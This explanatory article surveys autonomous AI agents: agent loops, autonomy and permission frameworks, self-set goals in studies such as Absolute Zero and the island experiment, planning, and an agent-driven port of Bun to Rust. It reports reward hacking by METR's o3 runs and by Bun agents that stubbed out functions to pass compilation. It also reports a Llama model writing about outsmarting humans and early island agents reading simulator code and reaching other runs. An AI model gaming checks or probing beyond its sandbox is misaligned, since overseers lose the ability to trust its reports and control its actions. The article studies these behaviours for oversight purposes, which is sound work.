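# Autonomous AI agents that set goals, plan and improve themselves: what they can do and how they can be governed

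## What an autonomous AI agent is

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, with little or no human involvement between steps. Companies use them to write software, search the web and answer customers, and AI developers use them to help build their next models. People who worry about human control focus on agents that might also pick their own tasks and alter themselves or their successors, because each of these abilities would remove a point at which a person now intervenes.

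Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s and still have no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent show in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook applied it to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. OpenAI currently defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed the order of the steps and a language model carries out each one, as in a program that always drafts a text, translates it and then stops. In an agent, the model's own output determines what happens next.

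### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program or another model grades the attempt, and a program adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, even while an agent works on a problem for hours.

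On its own, such a model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some papers say "harness"), turns the text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run some function. Codex's tools include one that runs commands on the computer, one that updates a written plan, and one that searches the web. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out, appends the output to the prompt as text, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains a message and no tool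 call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls before that happens.

The model therefore carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the scaffold includes in its input. Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together in one call, and a long job will exceed it. Codex handles this by "compaction", which replaces the accumulated history with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. Other scaffolds let the agent write notes to files and read them later. Anthropic treats a model with tools, retrieval (a way to look things up) and memory as the basic building block of agents, and describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It also notes that developers commonly add a second stopping rule, such as a maximum number of iterations, so that stopping does not depend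 on the model's output alone.

### An agent told to speed up training code

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a script that trains a small language model and asks it to make the script run as fast as possible, as long as the result still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The figures in the following run are invented, but the sequence of steps is typical.

The model's first reply calls tools to read the script and run it with a timer. The scaffold runs them and returns a time of 300 seconds. The model next calls a profiler, a program that records where the time goes, and the output shows that the chip is idle for a third of the run while it waits for data. The third reply edits the script to load each batch of data while the chip is still processing the previous one, then calls the checks and the timer again. The checks pass, and the run takes 200 seconds. The fourth reply switches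 the arithmetic to lower-precision numbers, which the chip handles faster. The run time falls to 110 seconds, but one check fails because the trained model makes too many errors. The model receives this failure as a few more lines of text, and its fifth reply restores full precision in the one calculation that needed it. The checks pass, and the run takes 120 seconds. The model then reports that the script runs two and a half times as fast, and the loop stops because this message contains no tool call.

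The engineer gave the agent a goal and a way to measure it. The agent chose the steps as it ran its loop, including work on data loading and numerical precision that she had not mentioned.

Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports an average speed-up of about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic was measuring its own models. People had also set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so the results are evidence of skill at improving a given piece of code, but little evidence of skill at deciding which code is worth improving.

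Agents need more instructions and record-keeping for longer jobs. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a set of agents that optimised attention kernels, the low-level programs that carry out one of the central calculations in a language model. The prompt first tells each agent to look for an existing working copy and a saved best version, read the latest entries in a progress log, and number its next attempt one higher than the last. This lets an agent that starts with an empty context window continue from where an earlier run stopped. Every change must pass a check before the agent measures the kernel's speed. Each agent shares one branch of the code with seven others, so the prompt also forbids commands that could destroy their work.

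A model can still emit a command that its prompt forbids, and only the scaffold or the operating system can block it. Codex describes the permissions in the prompt and also uses a sandbox to restrict what commands can access. According to Bolin, the sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

The running example measures training time in seconds, and an agent can lower that number without making the training any faster, for instance by tampering with the timer. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what its designer wanted the measure to capture. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test for detecting reward hacking in coding agents, defines it in nearly the same way, as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025),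 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a case close to the running example. In METR's Optimize LLM Foundry task, the agent also has to make a training script faster. METR found reward hacking in all 21 runs with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The agent computed the answer in advance and stored it, so the script only appeared to be very fast.

The term "reward hacking" is imprecise in two ways. First, an agent under evaluation usually receives no reward, so METR interprets the behavior testers see as a habit that earlier training rewarded. Second, it is not always clear which behavior counts. In another METR task, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it might not really be cheating.

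### Autonomy, capability and permission

The engineer could have approved every edit herself, or gone home and read the final message in the morning. Her choice changes the agent's autonomy, which is how far it acts without human involvement. It does not change the agent's capability, which is what it can accomplish, or its generality, which is the range of tasks it can handle. Permission is what somebody has authorised the agent to do, and an agent may be able to do much more than it is permitted to.

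Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate four dimensions and grade each from 0 to 5. Autonomy runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, up to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter: an agent that only observes scores 0 anywhere, one with tight limits inside a simulation scores 1, and one with comprehensive control over part of the physical world scores 5. Goal complexity starts at a single aim that the agent pursues directly. At level 4 the agent balances and sequences many subgoals, and at level 5 it can also generate goals of its own. Generality goes from one game to the whole range of human cognitive work. They then rate four systems:

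| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the two language models are now several generations old, but the table shows that the dimensions can vary separately. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating but differ on every other dimension. The car is the most autonomous of the four but is less general than a chatbot that cannot act without a person.

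An agent's efficacy depends heavily on where it is deployed. The speed-up agent has little efficacy when it edits a disposable copy of the script, and far more when it can write to the system that runs a company's real training jobs. The second case doesn't fit the scheme, which classes environments as simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) and has no category for an agent that changes live software directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy grid as a heuristic that needs refinement. In their view, the top level of autonomy is not a desirable aim unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and its alignment with human intentions is robust.

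Developers partly choose how autonomous an agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grade it by which of five roles is left to the user. They illustrate the roles with a research request about the economic effects of AI, but the roles fit the speed-up agent equally well.

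At the lowest level, the engineer is an operator. She decides to look at data loading first, writes the plan herself, and asks the agent to explain the profiler's output or complete a line of code. As a collaborator, she shares the plan with the agent. She might make the precision change herself because she knows which calculations are delicate, leave data loading to the agent, and take over its part whenever she likes. As a consultant, she no longer works on the code. The agent plans and makes the edits, and asks her at intervals for direction. She might reply that memory use matters as well as speed. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs her consent for an action such as installing new software. At the highest level, she is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

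The model, the tools and the computer can be identical in all five cases, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision. Even a weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough. The test that Feng and colleagues propose fits their definition less well. Testers would let the agent try a set of tasks alone and then add user involvement until its success rate passed some threshold. An agent that passed alone would get the highest level. Easier tasks would therefore raise an agent's level with no change in its design. The test measures the least help the agent needs, and a developer may well have good reasons to require more.

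*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. The capability rating limits how high the permission level can be. Reviewers then choose a level within that limit according to the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who would answer for a failure. At A1 a person calls on the agent for single, bounded tasks. At A2 the agent recommends actions and people carry them out. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but no longer oversee the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

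One of the company's systems finds gaps in drilling data, reads job logs to diagnose the cause and starts a job that fills in the missing records. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break "find and fix data gaps" into steps and coordinate several specialised agents. The company runs it at A3, with a person monitoring the outcomes and approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the drilling data. The company could switch it to A2, where staff would start the repairs themselves, without reassessing its abilities.

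The speed-up agent would fit well at A3 as long as it works on a copy, since the framework counts changes to version-controlled code as reversible. In a live training run, the engineer could still undo a faulty edit, but not recover the weeks of computing that a small numerical error may have spoiled before anyone noticed it. The evidence for the framework is so far limited to two deployments at one company, described by its own staff, without figures on whether the lower levels prevented any failures.

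### Four abilities that can come apart

Arguments about autonomous agents concern four abilities: setting goals, planning, writing and running code, and self-improvement, meaning that a system makes lasting changes to itself that raise its later performance. Existing systems show that an agent can be good at some of these and still be far from having the others. AlphaGo planned superbly within Go and learned partly by playing against itself, but it could not write code and had no goal beyond winning the game. The speed-up agent plans and codes, but its goal came from the engineer. Anthropic reports the same division in its own work, where Claude can often find the method once people have supplied the goal, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

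The speed-up agent doesn't improve itself either, although it works on code that trains models. The faster script trains some other model, and the agent's own weights and scaffold are unchanged after the run. The speed-up would feed back into the agent only if somebody used the script to train its successor, or if the agent had permission to change its own scaffold and keep the change.

Setting goals may be the easiest of the four to misjudge, because a program can do it without any skill at planning. A few lines of code that pick a task at random from a list already select a goal that no person chose. Whether the goal is any good and whether the program can reach it are separate questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put setting goals at the top of their scale of goal complexity, above handling many subgoals, which suggests that it arrives last, but this simple program can do it without being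 able to handle subgoals.

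## Where an agent's goals come from

An agent's goal can originate in four ways. In the simplest case, a person provides it, as when the engineer asked for a faster training script. The agent can also derive subgoals from a request, as it did when it set out to load each batch of data earlier. It would have had no reason to keep that subgoal if the timer had shown no gain. Some systems also propose tasks for their own training, and so practise on problems no person wrote. Finally, an agent can pursue a goal when nobody has told it what to do. A self-set goal is one that the system generated or selected itself and that is not just a step towards a goal someone gave it.

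Ordinary instructions can blur these distinctions. An agent told to "improve this company's profits" might raise prices, close a warehouse or design a new product, and the owner may have thought of none of these. They are still derived subgoals, because the owner can tell from the company's accounts whether each one raised profits. An agent can also pursue profit in harmful ways without having set itself a new end.

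The instruction "Find something useful to do" is harder to classify. If the agent spends the weekend tidying the documentation, that is closer to a self-set goal, though it could also be called a step towards being useful. The instruction gives no measure of usefulness, so the agent has to decide what would be useful, and to whom, before it can pick a task, and almost any harmless task would qualify. If the person had added that "useful" meant fewer failing tests, the agent would be back to deriving subgoals.

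### Learning systems that choose what to practise

In reinforcement learning, a person usually writes the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's attempts. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of what the agent is to achieve and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, z might be the coordinates where a block should end up, and R might return 1 when the block is within a centimetre of them and 0 otherwise. z can also be a sentence, with R a classifier trained to detect whether the sentence has come true.

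The owner who asks for profits supplies both a description of the goal (z) and a way to measure success (R), while the engineer who asks for something useful supplies only a very loose measure of success.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals and learns from its own measure of success. The agent observes its situation, samples a goal, acts, and stores what happened. It then computes its own rewards and uses them to improve its behaviour. It may also revise its set of goals and how it chooses among them. It can learn from failures too. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, the learning program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching that spot.

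Colas and colleagues count an agent as setting its own goals if it selects them, even if people wrote the list of possible goals and the reward function for each. More advanced agents also learn how to represent goals, which goals are possible, and how to tell when they have achieved one.

An agent that samples goals needs a rule for choosing them. One common rule favours novelty, meaning goals or outcomes the agent has seldom met. Another favours learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate on a goal over recent attempts. Suppose the robot arm's success at pushing a block has risen from 20% to 50%, while it always succeeds at touching the table and never succeeds at lifting an object bolted to the floor. Learning progress is 30 percentage points for pushing and zero for the other two, so the arm mostly practises pushing, and moves on once its success rate levels off. A known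 weakness of the novelty rule is that it favours watching a screen of random static, which is always new but contains nothing to learn.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models by training a single model to write programming exercises and solve them, with a Python interpreter checking its work.

Each exercise consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. One of the three is hidden, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

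Each round of training begins when the training software shows the model a few of its earlier exercises and prompts it to write a different one. The model writes a program and an input. Python runs the program, and the software discards it if it crashes, uses packages that could damage the machine, or returns different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output completes the answer key. For exercises in which the model must work out the program, it instead takes an existing program and proposes new inputs and a short description. The same model then tries several times to solve the exercise with one part hidden, and Python checks each attempt. When the input is hidden, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. The software rewards the model for both proposing and solving exercises, and adjusts its weights accordingly. The process started from one exercise, a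 program that returns its input unchanged.

A correct solution earns 1. The reward for proposing a valid exercise depends on s, the share of attempts in which the model solved it:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

An exercise that the model never solves or always solves therefore earns 0, while one that it solves 25% of the time earns 0.75 and one that it solves 75% of the time earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula favours exercises that the model rarely solves. A 10% success rate earns 0.9, while a 50% success rate earns 0.5. The formula also measures difficulty at one moment rather than learning progress. For example, if a program returns the last digit of a calculation far too long for the model to carry out, the model would guess correctly about 10% of the time, and the exercise would earn about 0.9 without teaching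 it anything.

The method still worked well. Each score below is an average across coding and mathematics tests, and model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

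The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model of the time, which was trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although all its exercises were about code. Llama did less well, and a rival method that used human-selected problems brought its score to 20.5.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from learning to choose good tasks. With the full method, the score of a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose model rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they rewarded only solving tasks and did not train the model to propose them, it still reached 45.4. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on checkable tasks, and little came from getting better at inventing them. Variety seems to have mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 when the model no longer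 saw its past tasks before writing a new one.

The "zero" in the title refers only to the problems used in this extra training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and people chose the three kinds of question, the judge and the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also flagged an "uh-oh moment", in which the Llama model wrote in its reasoning before an answer that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such worrying passages, all from Llama. These passages are weak evidence of a hidden goal, because a model can write a sinister sentence without acting on it, and the researchers did not show that the passages affected which exercises the model proposed. But the rewards depended only on the format and the final answer, so a model could write such things without penalty as long as its answers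 were right. The researchers concluded that a system that writes its own tasks still needs human oversight.

### Agents left without a task

Absolute Zero rewarded its model for choosing certain tasks. Three other experiments gave finished models freedom to choose and did no further training.

In the most modest of these studies, the agent chose a task because its instructions required it to. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built the agent on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and added a step in which it proposed a task before solving one. The agent could read, write and list files, and one file served as memory between runs. Its prompt also encouraged it to be curious. Over repeated runs without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that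 test for square numbers.

The agent solved these tasks very well, but they are standard exercises in programming courses. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice of tasks to the training data, in which such tasks are common, and suggest that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks. Some of the repetition occurred because the agent finished a task without noting that it had done so, then proposed the same task in the next run. The tasks became more varied when the prompt included an instruction to record each task with the action and the outcome. The study reports observations of one small model, without measurements, so it doesn't show how often any of this happens.

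In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six much stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, with ten cycles per run. The prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. Everything an agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next.

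Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven of them, the agent set up a project and worked through it. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started from the behaviour of ants and invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent. It wrote code for the algorithm, which it had no means of running, and then found four bugs by reading it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven runs, the agent turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 produced a different pattern each time.

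These differences between models are striking, but three runs per model is very few. Szeider also set the randomness of most models' outputs at or near zero, which tends to make repeated runs alike, though Grok's runs still differed. The prompt could easily have steered models towards writing about their own existence, because it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", explained that it existed in cycles, and told it to write private notes to itself. Szeider does not claim that the models are self-aware and thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation.

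No agent in his study asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents could do little except write notes and messages.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave their agents far more to do. They put 13 separate copies of a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on simulated islands and left each for 30 hours. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the agent's context window but kept its memory files.

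The agents built towers, climbed, tested the island's physics and invented sports, such as bowling with the rock as the ball and the cubes as pins. Their histories diverged although they had started from the same state. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island. One of the others wrongly noted early on that jumping was useless for climbing. It never stepped onto a raised platform and spent 25 consecutive sessions laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

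The agents also learned from their experience, without any change to their weights. Cloos and colleagues later gave each agent an hour on a fresh island with a stated goal, and compared it with a copy that had no memories. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 copies. The island starts with only enough cubes for two towers, so to build more, an agent had to create new cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents had also discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers hadn't known about their own simulator.

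The model chose the activities, but the software kept it going. The main runs included a file that described the agent as "naturally curious" and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues repeated the experiment with five agents that had no such file and a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description was probably not the cause. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The objects on the island probably also influenced what the agents did, since there were cubes to stack and a high peak to climb.

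The choice of model also greatly affected what the agents did. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things, even when their prompts gave them a curious character. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or maintaining their files, whereas OpenAI's models in Szeider's study started a project every time. The two studies used different model versions and scaffolds, so these results are compatible, but they are a reason not to assume that a model has one fixed way of behaving when left alone.

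Cloos and colleagues report that in early runs, before they had confined the agents to a sandbox, some agents read the source code of the simulated world, and some came across other runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the names of the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment. Nobody had asked them to look, and nothing suggests that they planned to escape. Still, their behaviour makes the results from Szeider's agents less reassuring about safety, because those agents had nothing outside their environment to explore.

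### Whether such goals belong to the system

These goals arguably did not belong to the systems, because people wrote the loop, the prompt and the training procedure, and human text supplied the ideas. Nachkov and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that no system is absolutely open-ended, since its design and prompt always constrain the goals it generates, and they are interested in behaviour that makes an agent appear to choose. The list of calculators and palindrome checkers looks more like a reflection of the training data than a choice.

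This objection would apply to people too, since they did not design the process that gave them their goals either. Colas and colleagues point out that the human drive to acquire skills emerged from evolution, yet we would not say that a child's plan to climb a particular tree belongs to evolution. An outside origin can't by itself settle whose goal it is, unless it matters that the process had a designer with intentions. That might matter if the designer had intended the particular goal, but Cloos and colleagues did not intend for sailboats to be a goal.

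They also argue that memorised examples alone cannot explain what their agents did, because the agents learned about an unfamiliar world and used what they learned. This is a good argument that the agents learned something, but a weaker one about where their goals came from. An agent can learn new physics in order to go bowling and still have got the idea of bowling from human writing.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an agent having its own goals. If selecting a goal is enough, then even the random task-picker mentioned earlier qualifies, which seems too broad. Colas and colleagues quote a psychological definition that also requires the organism to be committed to its goal. One can test commitment by checking whether the agent keeps its goal after an interruption or when a person suggests another. The evidence so far suggests that these agents are only weakly committed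 to their goals. The island agents returned to old activities after each reset, with the help of their notes, but they tended to become idle when left long enough. Nachkov's agent changed its choice of tasks when a user asked for something newer, and then lost the advice because it hadn't written it down. Whether more capable systems would hold on to their goals as the systems change is a separate problem.

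For some systems, whether goals come from the agent depends only on where one draws the agent's boundary. Agent57, a program that learns video games, has a mechanism that sets, before each round, the balance between the game's score and a bonus for curiosity. Its designers treated this mechanism as a training technique separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues note that if we count it as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals.

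Where the choice is made has practical consequences. In Absolute Zero, a formula that anyone can read determines which exercises earn a reward. Developers who dislike the resulting exercises can change the formula or add a filter. The island experiment had no such formula. An agent's choice of activity depended on the model's weights, its notes and its surroundings, so the only way to find out what it would do was to leave it there and watch. The people running such an agent can still change the model, the surroundings or the loop.

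Suppose the speed-up agent finishes its job overnight, and its scaffold answers every final message with a prompt to continue. The agent still has the permissions the engineer granted for the job, including the right to edit and run code. It might tidy its notes or begin a project of its own in her files. Her tests measure the script's speed, so she can't use them to judge whether the new project is a good idea. This is a problem regardless of whose goal the project serves. Cloos and colleagues, who would like to see more machine play, warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken oversight. They recommend allowing it only in purpose-built environments with extra monitoring and containment. The engineer's simplest precaution is to have the loop stop when the job is done.

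## How agents plan and carry out long tasks in code

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Computer scientists describe a planning problem by specifying the possible states of the world, the actions that turn one state into another, the starting state, and a test for whether a state meets the goal.

### Planning by search and planning in words

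Programmers have built planners on this definition since around 1970. In these classical planners, a person describes in advance what each action requires and what it changes. For a warehouse robot, "pick up box A" might require the robot to be beside the box with an empty gripper, and result in the robot holding the box. The planner searches the states that these actions can reach until it finds one that meets the goal. If the descriptions are accurate, the plan will work, and a complete search can also prove that no plan exists. But with 50 available actions there are about 100 quadrillion sequences of ten steps, so practical planners use rough estimates of the distance to the goal to decide which sequences to examine.

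The speed-up job fits this scheme badly. If the state is the contents of the script and the actions are the possible edits, nobody can list every edit, or describe an edit's effect on the running time without trying it. The agent had to run the script to learn that lower-precision arithmetic was faster and that it broke a check.

A language-model agent instead writes its plan in ordinary words, such as "profile the script, fix the largest delay, run the checks, repeat". The model has learned from its training what usually makes such scripts slow, so it skips most of the sequences that a blind search would examine. The plan stays in the prompt and influences the model's later replies. When the profiler's output is surprising, the model can rewrite the plan. The plan may be impossible, and the agent may not follow it. For problems that people can describe exactly, such as routing deliveries,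 a classical planner is often better, and an agent can run one as a tool.

Before 2025, some researchers argued that language models could not plan at all. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, held that the models mostly recalled plans similar to those in their training data, and pointed out that they did far worse when testers gave familiar objects and actions meaningless names. He proposed that a model should only suggest plans and that a separate program should verify them. Agents now finish coding projects that need a great deal of planning, so the claim that models cannot plan at all no longer holds. But these agents rely on separate verifiers, such as compilers and tests, much as Kambhampati proposed. Their success is therefore better evidence of how well a model plans with such checks than of how well it would plan without them.

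### Methods for longer jobs

An agent usually starts a long job by breaking it into subgoals that it can work on and test separately. In the running example, these were data loading and numerical precision. But subgoals can interact. In that run, loading the data took about 100 seconds and the calculations took 200. The agent's first edit made the two overlap, so the script took 200 seconds, and faster arithmetic then cut that to 120. If the agent cut the calculations to 80 seconds, the script would still take 100, because the chip would again be waiting for data. To speed up the script further, the agent would have to return to data loading, a subgoal it had already finished.

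An agent can also search over alternatives. It might make four copies of the script, try a different edit in each, keep the fastest copy that passes the checks, and try four more edits on that one. Three rounds of this take 12 runs, whereas following up every copy would take 84. But keeping only the fastest copy can miss good combinations of edits. For example, the agent might discard a copy that processes data in larger batches because it runs slower, even though the larger batches would speed up the script after a later edit freed some memory.

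METR tried this kind of search on a real training script, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The script comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% speed-up, and the contributors it interviewed said most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a late version of the script and a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the script about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

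These gains are much smaller than the 52-fold speed-up that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview on the company's own test. The models differ, but the starting point probably matters more, because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. METR also calculated the budget at which spending on an agent or on a person would produce the same improvement. It ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

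Long searches need external memory because the context window fills up. The speed-up agent could write to a file that a larger batch saved 20 seconds but failed the third check. Without that note, a later run would probably try the same edit again. A mistaken note does lasting damage, as it did when the island agent dismissed jumping as useless and never left the ground.

Finally, a lead agent can delegate parts of a task to other agents. It might assign data loading to one copy of the model and precision to another, giving each its own context window and only the files it needs. The copies work in parallel without having to read each other's failed attempts. But the lead agent has to describe each job fully, because the copies have only the information it passes on. Their edits also have to be combined, and may conflict.

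### Code as a means of action

An agent with a fixed set of tools can do only what the tools' designers provided for, unless it can also write and run code to combine them. For example, to test 20 batch sizes with a ready-made "run the script" tool, the model would have to make 20 calls and read 20 outputs. With code, it can use one tool call to run a short loop that tests all 20, discards those that fail the checks and prints the three fastest, so the model reads only three lines.

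The agent can also check its code by running a compiler, a test or a timer, which gives a result within minutes that doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of its edit. Tests are a weaker check when the agent also writes them, because the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests.

An agent can also write its own tools. When the lower-precision version failed its check, the speed-up agent could have written a program that ran both versions and reported the first calculation where their numbers diverged. It could then have saved that program and reused it on the next script. The scaffold is also a program, so an agent with the right permissions can edit its own scaffold.

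These abilities make a coding agent useful well beyond software, since programs control many things, from spreadsheets to laboratory instruments. They help much less when the agent can't easily measure success, such as when it has to judge whether a research question is worth asking rather than how fast a script runs.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A large project in 2026, the translation of Bun from Zig to Rust, used nearly all of these methods. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes with memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig over 11 days in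 May. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Every later agent could read the guide and the table, so these served as the project's shared memory. Sumner read both over himself and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

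The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid these commands, then divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

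The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the 64 agents divided among themselves. Some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, a form of reward hacking that lets the code compile without producing a working program. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

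At least two reviewing agents checked each change. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a library a piece of memory that Rust would have freed at the end of the current block of code, before the library needed it. The code compiled cleanly, but a reviewer caught the error.

After that, the agents worked through Bun's tests. In the two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip that Bun supports.

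Sumner's own part was substantial. He chose the goal and the language, designed the process, and decided to convert everything at once while keeping the program's structure. The agents did the translation and debugging. On most of the 11 days, he read their output and had Claude change their instructions when something went wrong. He then decided that the result was good enough to adopt.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The old program was a complete specification of the new one, and because Bun's tests were written in a third language, the same million or so checks applied to both versions. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in his own copy of Claude Code a Bun version number higher than any Bun had yet released, which gives some outside support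 to Sumner's claim that Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version since June. That is good evidence that the port works in daily use, though it doesn't show that the port is free of new bugs.

### How errors compound

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, and any failed step ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of success first falls below 50% at 69 steps.

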